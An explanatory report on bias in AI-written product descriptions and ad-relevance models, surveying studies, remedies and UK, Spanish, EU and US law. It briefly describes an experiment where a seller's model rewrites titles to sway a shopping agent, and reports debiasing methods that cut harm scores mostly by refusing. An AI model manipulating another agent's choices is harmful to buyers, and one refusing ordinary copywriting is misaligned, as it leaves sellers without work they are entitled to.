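Descriptions and advertisements can affect shoppers only if a platform shows them, and AI-written ones may be shown less often. Fang and colleagues report a test in which the shopping platform had a model rewrite product titles for Google advertisements. The test covered 1.2 million products over twelve days in January 2024. Advertisements with rewritten titles got fewer views and clicks than those with the sellers' own titles, although the fall in sales was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the model dropped words that shoppers search for, so Google rated the advertisements as less relevant. They also suggest that Google may have recognised the titles as machine-written and ranked them lower.

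Advertising companies now also use language models to judge how relevant an ad is to a search. A search for a black hat may match hundreds of ads, with room to show only three or four. If the platform drops the ads that a model rates as a poor fit, the model's biases affect which sellers' ads shoppers see. In their study for Microsoft, Wang and colleagues tested whether these ratings depend on the advertiser's name, the language or the demographic group named in the search, none of which should make a difference.

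The researchers tested two models. GPT-4o labelled each match between a search and an advertisement as good, fair or bad. A smaller model, Qwen-7B, was trained on 700,000 examples to estimate the probability that the advertisement was relevant. To protect business secrets, Microsoft shifted most of the published figures by undisclosed amounts, which kept the differences between advertisers accurate but not the levels themselves.

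To test the effect of names, the researchers took 2,000 retail advertisements from real records, along with searches that mentioned no company. They changed only the advertiser's name, using each of six retailers' names in turn. GPT-4o rejected 14.6 per cent of the advertisements when they carried the name of Retailer A, a large and well-known company, and 15.1 to 16.6 per cent when they carried the other five names. A small shop with the same copy could therefore receive up to about 200 more rejections in every 10,000 verdicts. The better-known of two job sites also did better in a similar test with 878 job advertisements.

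Fame cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected Retailer E's advertisements most often, while Qwen-7B gave them the highest average score of the six. Both models also rated the advertisements higher under the shops' original names than under any replacement. This may be because a shop's real name often contains a clue to what it sells, which the new name removed.

Changing the language had a larger effect. The researchers translated 2,000 pairs of searches and advertisements from English into Chinese and Finnish. When GPT-4o labelled the same English pairs twice, its labels matched 94.6 per cent of the time. Its labels for the translated pairs matched its English labels 83.7 per cent of the time in Chinese and 81.8 per cent in Finnish. GPT-4o rated the Chinese versions more favourably than the Finnish, while Qwen-7B rated the Finnish versions much more favourably. A seller who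 advertises in several languages could therefore gain or lose visibility when the platform changes its model.

The demographic tests used invented searches with real advertisements for jobs, housing and loans. Qwen-7B scored engineering jobs higher for men and nursing jobs higher for women, with nursing scores of 0.87 for the women's search and 0.25 for the men's. GPT-4o showed the same pattern for both jobs. It also rated an advertisement for loans of up to $100,000 as good in all ten runs for men and fair in all ten for women, although Microsoft altered these counts slightly. Qwen-7B scored the same loans a little higher for women.

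On race, Qwen-7B gave luxury houses a lower score for "Black people" than for "White people" (0.54 against 0.63) and low-cost houses a higher one (0.82 against 0.61). The pattern was the same with "African Americans". GPT-4o instead rated both kinds of housing as a better fit for Black people than for White people. The researchers selected the printed GPT-4o examples for their large differences, so the examples show that these biases exist but not how common they are. Few people mention their gender or race in a search, which limits how often the problem would arise in this form.

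### Hiding names and rebalancing the training data

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies for the bias towards certain advertisers. One was to remove the company's name from the advertisement before the model judged it, so that the model couldn't favour the name. They compared the model's verdicts with human labels to see whether removing the name made them less accurate.

The researchers measured Qwen-7B's accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen relevant advertisement above an irrelevant one. Hiding company names left AUC at 0.814 when the search named no company, but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.766 when the search did name one, because the model could not tell whether an advertisement came from the company the customer asked for. GPT-4o lost no accuracy in either case, but the researchers ran that test only once. A sensible rule is to hide company names unless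 the search includes one.

The other remedy was to change what Qwen-7B learned about Retailer A. The researchers retrained it after removing half of Retailer A's examples at random, and again after removing half of only those labelled good or fair. Averaging the published scores gives Retailer A's lead over the other five retailers:

| Training data | Retailer A's average lead |
|---|---|
| All 700,000 examples | 1.5 points |
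| Half of Retailer A's examples removed at random | 1.4 points |
| Half of its good and fair examples removed | 0.0 points |

Randomly removing Retailer A's examples left the same proportion of favourable ones, so the model still learned that its advertisements were usually relevant. Removing favourable examples lowered that proportion and eliminated Retailer A's average lead, although the other retailers still differed among themselves. The lead disappeared mainly because the other retailers' scores rose, while Retailer A's barely changed. This is an odd way for the remedy to work, and the paper reports only one retrained model of each kind. Repeating the training would show how much of the change was due to chance.

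The researchers did not try to correct biases of language, gender or race. A method similar to hiding names could partly address gender bias. A platform could remove "for women" from a job search before judging whether an engineering advertisement fits, but in a search for shoes those words are part of what the customer wants.

Software may soon buy products as well as screen them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model shops from a page of eight products and another, acting for a seller, rewrites a product's title to make the first model more likely to choose it. The seller's model uses the competitors' sales from 200 simulated purchases to adjust the wording. If the shopping model had learned to associate toughness with boys, this process could favor copy that repeats the association, even if no human shopper had responded to it.

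## Ways to reduce the bias and how well they work

A shop can try to reduce bias in its copy by withholding gender and ethnicity from the model, changing the prompt, retraining the model, filtering phrases, having a second model check the draft, or relying on the seller to approve it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on stories, recommendations or job advertisements, but nobody appears to have published a test on product descriptions.

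An invented listing shows the kind of copy the remedies are meant to fix. A seller enters "Girls' jeans, dark blue, size 10, stretch denim, adjustable waist, reinforced knees", and the model returns: "Your girl will turn heads in these flattering jeans! The dressy denim gives her a lovely silhouette, and the stretchy waist fits every girl. Perfect for parties and shopping trips. Order today." The draft uses clichés, makes a false claim about fit, and leaves out the reinforced knees, which may be the detail a parent most wants to know.

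| Remedy | What it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the group | Wording the model adds because it knows the group | Buyers may lose information about fit |
| Change the prompt | Any bias the prompt describes | Results differ from model to model |
| Retrain the model | Habits spread over many descriptions | Data, computing and fresh tests for each new model |
| Filter phrases | Known phrases such as "fits every girl" | Missed synonyms and lost harmless uses |
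| Add a second model | Bias that depends on context, and missing facts | Another model run per listing, and possible new errors |
| Ask the seller | Mistakes about the item itself | The seller's time |

### Withholding the group

If the model isn't told that the jeans are for girls, it should be less likely to call them flattering. It might write: "Dark blue stretch jeans with an adjustable waist and reinforced knees. Size 10. Tough, comfortable and ready for adventure. Order today."

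When the model isn't told the department, its copy mentions the knees again and leaves out the silhouette. But a buyer can no longer tell whether the jeans have a girls' cut, or whether size 10 is a child's size or a woman's. The phrase "ready for adventure" is also a concern, because the model may be falling back on the wording it uses for boys.

Ordinary software could restore the fit information by adding "Girls' size 10" from the form after the model has finished. This would also help with search, since many parents type "girls' jeans". If a shop deletes gendered terms everywhere, those parents might not find the product. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of the two models they tested, which became less accurate on searches that named a company when company names were hidden. The shop can keep the term in the title and search filters but leave it out of the copywriting prompt.

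The best evidence for withholding gender information from the model is indirect. In eBay categories without a gender field, Kelly and colleagues found few descriptions that assumed a buyer's gender, but those categories did not include clothes. Replacing the department with "unisex" may not be enough, because the researchers warn that a model could still describe unisex sports equipment as "suitable for men and women", which leaves out non-binary people.

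Withholding the seller's entry for the customer group also fails if the software infers the group itself. In 2023 Amazon said its models could infer a shirt's collar style from a picture, and it now says its AI tools generate more than 70 per cent of the product attributes it requires. eBay's photo-based tool writes titles and item details as well as descriptions. Such a tool could guess "Girls" from the embroidery on a pocket and use that guess when writing the copy.

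### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is an easy first step. *StereoTales* (2026) tested two instructions on 23 models with 3,555 story prompts. Asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity" made almost no difference to the stereotypes in the stories. Telling the models not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes" reduced harmful associations across models from different companies. It also reduced the total number of associations, so the stories may have lost some harmless detail.

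A similar ban worked poorly when Luca and colleagues had models guess shoppers' genders, and asking GPT-3 for unbiased job advertisements barely changed their masculine wording. The results for stories are newer and cover far more models, but they may not apply to marketing copy because stories aren't written to sell a product.

General appeals to fairness can even make a model's output less fair. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) gave three small models the job histories of 300 people and asked for five suitable job titles for each person. The prompt referred to each person as "this user", "her", "him" or "them". The researchers measured how much the list for each pronoun overlapped with the list for "this user", on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest overlap among the three pronouns, so a lower figure is fairer.

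| Instruction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Act as an unbiased recommender | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Reflect on possible biases | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Avoid bias about gender in particular | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 |

Both general instructions widened the gender gap in all three models. An instruction that named gender narrowed the gap in two models but nearly tripled it in Gemma. The paper's largest improvement, 74 per cent, comes from a test of age bias, not gender bias, so a shop that used the same prompt to reduce gender bias in its descriptions of girls' jeans could increase it.

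Earlier work also found that the effects of prompting vary between models. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, had seven small models complete questions about 171 social groups, with and without a safety prompt. Five of the models portrayed the groups more favourably with the prompt, but toxic answers rose from 12 to 60 in Sailor and from 162 to 222 in Falcon. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found no prompting strategy that worked consistently across models. The better of two self-correction prompts lowered its measure of biased choices from 12.7 to 9.0 per cent in Llama 70B, but only from 32.3 to 29.6 per cent in Falcon 40B.

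These models are all older or smaller than today's best, and a current model may follow instructions more reliably. A shop still has to test its prompt on the model it uses, and again when that model changes. An instruction about the copy itself seems more promising than one about fairness. For the jeans, it could be "Describe the fabric, cut, size and condition, and do not mention how the wearer will look or what she enjoys". Running it on a few hundred counterfactual pairs would show whether it works.

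### Retraining the model

Training can change patterns that show up only across many descriptions, such as calling boys' clothes tough more often than girls'. Further training on a small set of less biased advertisements reduced bias in GPT-3's job advertisements far more than prompting did. Training on inclusive listings weakened the link between gender and toys in word embeddings. Rebalancing the labels in the training data also reduced one retailer's advantage in the advertising test by Wang and colleagues.

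More recently, *Debias It Yourself* (2026) achieved a modest reduction in bias by training a model to correct its own biases. Across 50 open-ended completions, the average score for stereotyping, demeaning language and unfair generalisations fell from 0.96 to 0.76 on a combined scale from 0 to 6. Specificity fell only slightly, from 1.66 to 1.60 out of 2, and refusals did not increase. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sample was small and the initial bias score was already low.

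Most sellers cannot use this remedy, because they write with whatever model the platform supplies. A platform that trains its own model can use it, but may undo the benefit if it then selects for text that draws clicks.

### Filtering phrases

A filter searches the finished text for listed words and deletes or replaces them. If the list contains only gendered words, the jeans description becomes: "Your child will turn heads in these flattering jeans! The dressy denim gives them a lovely silhouette, and the stretchy waist fits every child. Perfect for parties and shopping trips. Order today." The description no longer mentions girls, but it still reflects all the model's assumptions about them, including the focus on looks, parties and shopping.

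Pauli and colleagues found some evidence of this when they checked their judging model. They replaced words like "woman" with neutral ones in persuasive messages and had the model compare the messages again. Across 19 kinds of persuasive language, the ranking of the differences between messages to women and men hardly changed, with correlations of 0.991 for personal messages and 0.987 for political arguments. The differences could still have become smaller, because a rank correlation doesn't detect a uniform reduction. The words that revealed which group a message was for included "family" and "support" for women and "freedom" and "lead" for men, which a sensible filter would not ban.

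A longer list of words to delete could include "flattering", "silhouette" and "turn heads". It would still miss "she'll look adorable", and it would remove "flattering" from a description of a lamp's light. "Tough" is even harder to handle, because it can fairly describe jeans with reinforced knees and is biased only if the model uses it just for boys.

Filters work much better on stock phrases whose meaning hardly varies. A shop could remove "fits every girl" without losing any true information. It could also close the gender gap in calls to action by deleting "order today" and its variants from all its copy, but it would lose whatever sales those phrases bring in, which nobody has measured. The shop would also need to check that the model had not switched to some other form of encouragement for one gender. Islam's edits to climate messages narrowed the gap in word counts without narrowing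 the difference in tone.

### Having a second model check or rewrite the draft

A second model can consider context, so it can leave the lamp description unchanged and flag the one for the jeans. If it is told to keep only the details the seller supplied, it might produce: "Girls' jeans in dark blue stretch denim, size 10. The waist is adjustable and the knees are reinforced."

The revised copy keeps "Girls'", which here indicates the cut and size. It drops the sales language, and a seller may well complain that it reads like a label. The second model could mention the knees only because it saw the seller's input. If it had received only the first draft, it could have removed the mention of the silhouette but not restored the missing fact. A platform that checks only drafts will therefore overlook one of the more serious kinds of bias, in which one group's copy contains less information.

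The model that corrects the copy should probably not be the one that wrote it. *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used a benchmark of questions designed to expose social bias, and found that correction by another model could reduce bias more than self-correction. Explicit instructions and feedback made the results more consistent. A model with little initial bias did well enough correcting itself.

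Self-revision achieved less in the open-ended test in *Debias It Yourself*. One version lowered the harm score from 0.96 to 0.88 and another to 0.76, but the second made the text less specific and raised the refusal score from 0.10 to 0.34 out of 2. Five other methods cut harm to 0.10 or less, mostly by refusing, with refusal scores of at least 1.78. Those methods would rank first on harm score alone, even though a refusal gives a shop no copy to use.

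Checking every description by machine still leaves work for people. GPT-4o kept 120 of the 10,000 eBay descriptions as possibly biased after the annotators' first pass. At that rate, eBay's half a million new listings a day would leave about 6,000 for people to read. A platform would more likely rewrite the flagged descriptions automatically and have people check a sample, including some that the model had not flagged.

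### When the correction goes too far

Neutral wording can leave a group out entirely. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal of unstated gender, such as a bear or a rabbit, sets off for a river, farm, kitchen or shop. They sorted 23,800 stories by the pronouns the models used and compared them with 1,327 continuations that people wrote for an almost identical opening.

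| Animal's gender | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 39.9% | 40.6% |
| Female | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Neutral or no pronoun | 46.7% | 57.2% |

The models used neutral wording more often than people did, but this reduced only the share of female animals. Olmo 3 was the most neutral model, at 85 per cent, but it still made 12 per cent of its animals male and only about 3 per cent female. GPT-5.1 made 65.2 per cent of its animals male, the highest share of the six models and well above the average, although it was the newer of the two OpenAI models tested.

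In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. This is a hypothesis, because outsiders cannot inspect how the companies trained these models. The comparison with human writers is also imperfect, because those writers were readers of a data journalism site and wrote only about animals going to the river, although the setting made little difference to the models.

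Stories about bears differ from product copy, but the same thing could happen in a shop's catalogue. An instruction to write neutrally might change "for girls" to "for children" but leave "for boys" alone. The catalogue would then list products for boys and products for children, but none specifically for girls, and no single description would look wrong. Counting mentions of each group before and after adding the instruction would reveal the problem.

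What counts as neutral wording depends on the language. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), a study of Polish, uses an editing prompt that treats the masculine plural for "patients" as exclusionary when the group is mixed and requires the feminine title for a female director. A shop writing in English can often include women by leaving gender out, but one writing in Polish may have to put it in. Some shoppers also want to see their group named, as in the experiment with shampoo for Black women, where deleting the group from the label would have removed the reason to buy.

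Models can also overcorrect. Rotar and colleagues give an example in which a model told to avoid bias recommended mainly news about women to a reader whom the prompt called "her". The equivalent for the jeans would be "Who says girls can't be tough?", which replaces the cliché but still bases the pitch on what girls are like. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, warns that careless corrections can create new harms. It also cites models that became less accurate at matching images to text after researchers added fairness constraints. Tools that write listings from photographs depend on that skill, so a platform should check that a fairer tool still identifies the jeans correctly.

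### Asking the seller to approve the text

The platforms' main safeguard is review by the seller. eBay lets sellers use its suggested description as it is or edit it, and holds them responsible for its accuracy. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* says sellers can customise, accept or decline suggestions with a click. Amazon presents this as a way to keep sellers in control, and does not ask them to look for stereotypes.

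Sellers seem to change little of the text that Amazon's AI generates for their listings. In 2023 Amazon said that most of its early testers used the text directly. PYMNTS's *Amazon Introduces GenAI to Create Product Listings From Sellers’ Websites* reports that in early 2024 sellers approved nearly 80 per cent of the listings with minimal edits. By May 2025, Amazon put the figure at about 90 per cent. The rise could be due to better drafts or to sellers no longer reading them closely. Data on what sellers changed in the remaining tenth would help to show which, but Amazon has not published it.

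eBay's early acceptance rate of 95 per cent covers only sellers who used the tool. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 that about 30 per cent of those who saw it did so. The other 70 per cent may include people who disliked the copy, so approval rates among users alone make the text look more acceptable than it was.

Bulk tools leave even less time for reading each listing. Balasubramanian's *Magical Bulk Listing Tool is eBay’s Latest AI-Powered Time Saver for Sellers* describes a tool that turns hundreds of photographs into draft listings at once, which the seller then reviews "for accuracy". One business owner quoted by Amazon redid a catalogue of more than a thousand listings in hours. If that took ten hours, each listing got less than 36 seconds on average, including the time the software took to write it.

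Some sellers have published text that they cannot have read. In January 2024, shoppers found products on Amazon whose names were error messages from OpenAI's chatbot. In *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, Tangermann describes a chest of drawers named "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request", followed by a reference to OpenAI's policy. The listing also gave the wrong number of drawers. In the text for a hose, the chatbot declined to use trademarked brand names, and a listing for outdoor chairs described them as suitable for "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]". The AI Incident Database links to a Washington Post report on another product, whose name was a chatbot's apology for lacking the information it needed.

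ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024) reports similar listings on eBay and blames bulk sellers who publish thousands of titles and descriptions without catching the errors. Amazon removed the listings and, according to OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024), said it was improving its review systems. The sellers appear to have pasted in text from ChatGPT, so the episode is weak evidence about Amazon's own tool, and nobody counted the affected listings. But sellers and platforms missed refusals that appeared as product names, so they will easily miss "flattering" in the second sentence of a description.

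eBay also gave seller approval as its reason for not labelling AI-written descriptions, according to Digital Commerce 360. In a Gartner survey quoted in the same article, 66 per cent of 303 consumers were concerned about discrimination or bias in generative AI. Without a label, they cannot tell which descriptions to read with that in mind.

A better approval screen could highlight whatever the model added to the seller's details and list what it left out. For the jeans, it would highlight "turn heads", "flattering", "fits every girl" and "parties and shopping trips", and list the reinforced knees as missing. The seller would have to keep or delete a few phrases, which takes longer than one click but far less time than rewriting the text. A platform could test this by giving the new screen to a random half of its sellers and comparing what the two halves publish.

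## Legal responsibility for biased copy

A seller who publishes a machine-written description usually becomes legally responsible for it, even if the platform's tool wrote all of it. Whether the wording breaks a rule depends on the country and on what is being advertised. British advertising rules cover gender stereotypes in copy for any product, and Spain's toy makers have their own stricter code. In the United States, a stereotype in copy for jeans is seldom unlawful, but a landlord who advertises a preference for tenants of one religion usually breaks federal law.

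### The British rule on gender stereotypes

In the United Kingdom, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), an industry body, writes the code for advertisements outside television and radio. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Rule 4.9 of the code bans "gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence". The rule took effect on 14 June 2019, according to CAP's advice page *Harm and offence*.

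*Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm*, from CAP and its broadcasting equivalent, BCAP, allows advertisements to show a woman cleaning or a man doing DIY. However, they should not suggest that such a role always belongs to one gender, is the only option for that gender, or is something the other gender never does. Examples of probable breaches include an adventurous man next to a dainty woman, and the line "so easy, even a man can do it". Advertisers may address one gender, particularly for products developed for it.

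The code has covered companies' own websites since 2011. CAP's *Remit* guidance on websites explains that plain product information can count as advertising, such as back-cover text about a book on Amazon. CAP's advice on marketplaces extends the code to business sellers on sites such as Amazon and eBay but exempts private individuals selling things they no longer need. The parent with the outgrown track pants could therefore publish "fits every active boy" without risking an ASA ruling, while a shop that used the same tool and published the same sentence could face a complaint.

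In 2026 the ASA applied the rule to a single line of marketplace copy. An Amazon listing for a radiator shelf included a picture headed "EASY TO INSTALL", with the words "Girls can also install it easily" underneath. The seller said it had only meant that beginners could manage the job. The ASA decided that shoppers would take "girls" to mean women in general, and the line to mean that putting up shelves is normally a man's task. It upheld the complaint on 27 May (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The seller had already removed the picture and changed similar wording to "Easy to install, even for beginners". Amazon said the listing broke its own policies. The ASA can't impose fines, so it ordered that the advertisement not be used again in that form.

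The rule works better against blatant lines like that one than against the patterns researchers found on eBay. The ASA judges each advertisement as a whole and in context. It ruled against a Volkswagen advertisement that showed adventurous men alongside a woman in a caring role, because viewers saw the contrast in one film. A shop that calls boys' jeans tough on one page and girls' jeans flattering on another makes much the same contrast, but across separate pages. A complaint about either page would probably fail, even if a count of 10,000 descriptions showed a large difference in how the shop described boys' and girls' clothes.

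Rule 4.9 covers only gender. Complaints about racial stereotypes usually fall under the general rules on harm and offence, as in a 2025 ruling on a television advertisement for a skin product. According to Mondaq's *ASA monthly insights August 2025* (2025), the ASA found the advertisement likely to reinforce the idea that black skin is a problem and white skin superior. The ASA ruled against it even though the advertiser had not intended that message and some viewers might have missed it. A seller is therefore unlikely to avoid a similar ruling by arguing that a language model had no intentions.

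### When software makes the advertisement

The ASA's codes have no rules specific to AI and apply whether a person or a machine wrote the copy. ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* tells advertisers that they are responsible for any AI output they use and should check it for "harmful, discriminatory stereotypes". ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* says that British law has no blanket duty to tell the public that AI made an advertisement. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) lists the Equality Act 2010 among the laws that apply, though the Act deals more with refusing or mistreating customers than with stereotyping them.

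Sellers have had little success blaming automation. In a March 2023 case described by the law firm Lewis Silkin, Google's Performance Max system picked an image from the website of the underwear brand Stripe & Stare and put it in an advertisement. The ASA found that the image objectified the model and held the brand responsible. Mondaq's *After the ASA upholds complaints against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry* describes a ruling against an advertisement for Phlo Technologies. Google's software had produced the headline "Weight Loss Injections", which broke the ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public.

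The ASA has probably gone furthest in the case of Golden Vape, a small e-cigarette seller. RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* explains that the company had only listed its product on eBay. Another website turned the listing into a Google advertisement without the company's knowledge, but the ASA still held Golden Vape responsible. Asian Trader reports that eBay's user agreement allows third parties to do this and gives sellers no way to opt out.

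This is a harsh rule for sellers, and it is harder to justify when a platform rewrites descriptions for individual shoppers, as Amazon says it does. If Amazon's software added a stereotype to one customer's version of a page, the seller could not have checked it beforehand and might never see it. The ASA can rule against a platform over its own advertisements. Gordons' *ASA ruling on online department store* (2026) reports a decision against Debenhams over prices in banners on its website, although Debenhams pointed out that it acts as a marketplace for other retailers. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same reasoning covers a personalised description of another company's product.

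In August 2023 the ASA was not aware of having ruled on any advertisement created with AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *New guidance for AI generated ads* (2023). It has since ruled against AI-generated images, but apparently never against a language model's text for gender or ethnic bias. The record may be incomplete, because the ASA does not need to find out whether AI wrote an advertisement. The radiator shelf ruling, for example, does not indicate whether AI was used.

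### Spain's code for toys

Spain's toy makers accept much stricter limits on wording. The advertising code of the Spanish toy manufacturers' association (AEFJ), *Código de autorregulación de la publicidad infantil de juguetes* (2022), took effect on 1 December 2022. Under Norm 37, companies should not present a toy as only for one sex, and should avoid the labels "for boys" and "for girls". Under Norm 35, they should not associate toys about care, housework or beauty exclusively with girls, or toys about experiments, physical activity or technology exclusively with boys.

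The code also bars companies from urging children directly to buy a toy or from using words such as "now" to create a sense of urgency. "Order today" would therefore be risky even in copy without any stereotype.

The code covers advertising that is aimed at, or mainly reaches, children under 15, and one test is whether the product itself is mainly for children. An online toy description could therefore be covered even though a parent is likely to read it, but packaging is generally outside the code. The main limit is that the code binds only association members that have signed it, so it does not bind a marketplace seller who imports toys and has never heard of it.

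Companies that have signed the toy advertising code must send every toy advertisement to Autocontrol, Spain's advertising self-regulator, for binding advice before they use it. Autocontrol has three working days to reply, which is workable for a television campaign but not for a tool that writes thousands of listings in an afternoon. Consumers can complain to Autocontrol's jury free of charge. Under Autocontrol's general advertising code, the jury has ruled against supermarket catalogues that sorted toys by sex, even though some supermarkets argued that they had only distributed their suppliers' material.

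Spain's advertising statute is narrower but applies to everyone. BOE's *Ley 34/1988, de 11 de noviembre, General de Publicidad* (1988) makes it unlawful for advertising to portray women in a degrading way, including by using their bodies as objects unconnected with the product. Copy that describes a toy kitchen as "for girls" is much milder than the portrayals this provision prohibits.

### What European Union law adds

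The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes targeting job advertisements and assessing whether people can repay a loan, but not writing product descriptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, but this would not affect a shop that uses AI only to describe its products.

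The Act's transparency rules are more relevant to product copy. Companies that supply text-generating systems must mark the output as artificial in a way software can detect, unless the system only assists with ordinary editing. A business that publishes AI-written text must disclose that AI wrote it only if the text informs readers about matters of public interest, so a description of track pants needs no disclosure. Neither duty concerns stereotypes, so a correctly labelled description could still say that the pants fit every active boy.

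In consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements that could change what a shopper decides to buy. Describing a medium dress as suiting "all shapes and sizes" might break this rule, though the seller could reply that the Directive allows obvious exaggeration. A true but stereotyped description usually gives a shopper no legal claim under the Directive.

The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services excludes the content of advertising, so it does not cover gender bias in advertisements, the subject of most of the evidence on biased copy. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 has no such exclusion and covers goods, services and housing. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by publicly stating that it would not hire people of certain ethnic origins, even though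 no rejected applicant had come forward. However, the employer had said it would exclude people, and most ethnic stereotypes in product copy involve no such statement.

EU law may also give platforms less protection than they have elsewhere. A website that only hosts other people's content is generally not liable for illegal material until it learns of it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a trade mark case, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose this protection if it helps sellers by improving the presentation of their offers or promoting them. Providing a tool that writes the whole description seems to be help of that kind. The court decided the case long before such tools existed, so a platform could argue that the ruling doesn't cover them, particularly if the seller had approved the text.

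### Goods, homes, jobs and credit in the United States

No American federal law generally bans stereotypes in advertisements for ordinary goods. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false claims, and some state laws stop shops from turning customers away because of their sex, but calling a pair of girls' jeans "flattering" is neither a false claim nor a refusal of service. California requires large department stores to have a gender-neutral section for children's items, but that law covers shelves in physical shops and doesn't affect the wording of a web page.

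The Fair Housing Act prohibits making or publishing an advertisement for a home for sale or rent that indicates a preference based on a protected characteristic. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven characteristics as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which mainly concerns families with children. Courts generally ask how an ordinary reader would understand the advertisement, so an agent can break the law without meaning to.

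Title VII of the Civil Rights Act places a similar ban on job advertisements, with a narrow exception when sex, religion or national origin is a genuine requirement of the job. Credit rules bar lenders from discouraging applicants on grounds such as race or sex. Writing "handsome carpenter" in a job advertisement, as GPT-3 once did, is therefore a legal risk, but calling a men's shirt "handsome" is not.

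A model could easily add a discriminatory preference to a property listing. For example, if an agent enters "two-bedroom flat, third floor, near St Mary's Church, playground opposite", the model might write "Perfect for a young Christian family!" The agent's input describes only the flat and its location, but the model's copy expresses a preference for tenants based on religion and familial status. "Near St Mary's Church, with a playground opposite" would give tenants the same information without expressing that preference.

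Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance found that models connect race with place. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to recommend five postal areas in each of four American cities, and changed only the buyer's stated race. For every combination of race and city, at least one model tended to recommend areas where more people of the buyer's race lived. More models usually did so when the prompt also included the buyer's preferences. The models are now old and the test did not involve writing listings, but an agent who asked for copy aimed at a particular group would risk getting the same associations.

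Federal guidance on this subject has been shrinking. In April 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published guidance on housing advertisements on digital platforms, and an official stressed that the Fair Housing Act applies when AI does the work, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising*. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) withdrew the 2024 guidance, effective 17 September 2025. Williams (2026), in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, reports that HUD withdrew 13 more documents, mostly about fair housing, in July 2026.

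The Act has not changed. HUD confirmed in its notice that it can still enforce the Act and that people can sue within two years. In January 2026, HUD also proposed dropping its rule on disparate impact, which covers neutral policies that harm one group more than others. *Next Steps For Fair Housing Enforcement As HUD Backs Out* (Rusovki and Silver, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider retreat by the agency. Dropping the rule would make it harder to challenge software that shows homes to some groups less often. It would matter much less for copy such as "Perfect for a young Christian family", because the preference is in the text.

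The platform might be liable too, depending on how courts apply Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for content that somebody else provides. In 2008 one federal appeals court protected Craigslist from a claim over discriminatory housing notices written by its users. Another denied Roommates.com protection because the site required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, although the site later won because the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a flatmate. A platform whose own model adds "Christian" to an agent's notes seems closer to Roommates.com than to Craigslist. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI-written property listing, and no American regulator appears to have penalised anyone over one.

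### Three sample texts

The table applies these rules to three invented lines, on the assumption that a platform's tool wrote each one and a business published it.

| Sample text | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyjamas "designed exclusively for men" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A toy kitchen "for little girls" | Probably allowed | Breaches Spain's toy code if the company has signed it | Allowed |
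| A flat "perfect for Christian families" | Possibly unlawful | Depends on national law | Probably unlawful |

The pyjamas are the easiest case, because British advertisers may aim a product at one gender even if anybody can wear it. The ASA would probably object only if the copy went further, for example by suggesting that men who wear other pyjamas are unmanly.

CAP and BCAP allow copy that aims the toy kitchen at girls, as long as it doesn't explicitly present the toy as unsuitable for boys. "For little girls" comes close to the limit, and "for little girls, while their brothers build things" would probably cross it. In Spain, "for little girls" alone breaches the code. The toy company would have to answer to Autocontrol's jury and could not pass the complaint to the supplier of its writing tool.

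The flat listing carries the most serious consequences. An American landlord or agent could face a federal complaint or a lawsuit, and the platform could also be a defendant if Section 230 did not protect it. In Britain, the phrase could be evidence that the landlord meant to turn other tenants away, which the Equality Act generally forbids. EU law does not ban religious discrimination in housing, so each country sets its own rules, but the Racial Equality Directive would cover a listing for a flat "perfect for white families". A listing for a flat "perfect for cyclists" would be lawful in all these places, because discrimination law does not protect people who prefer to drive.
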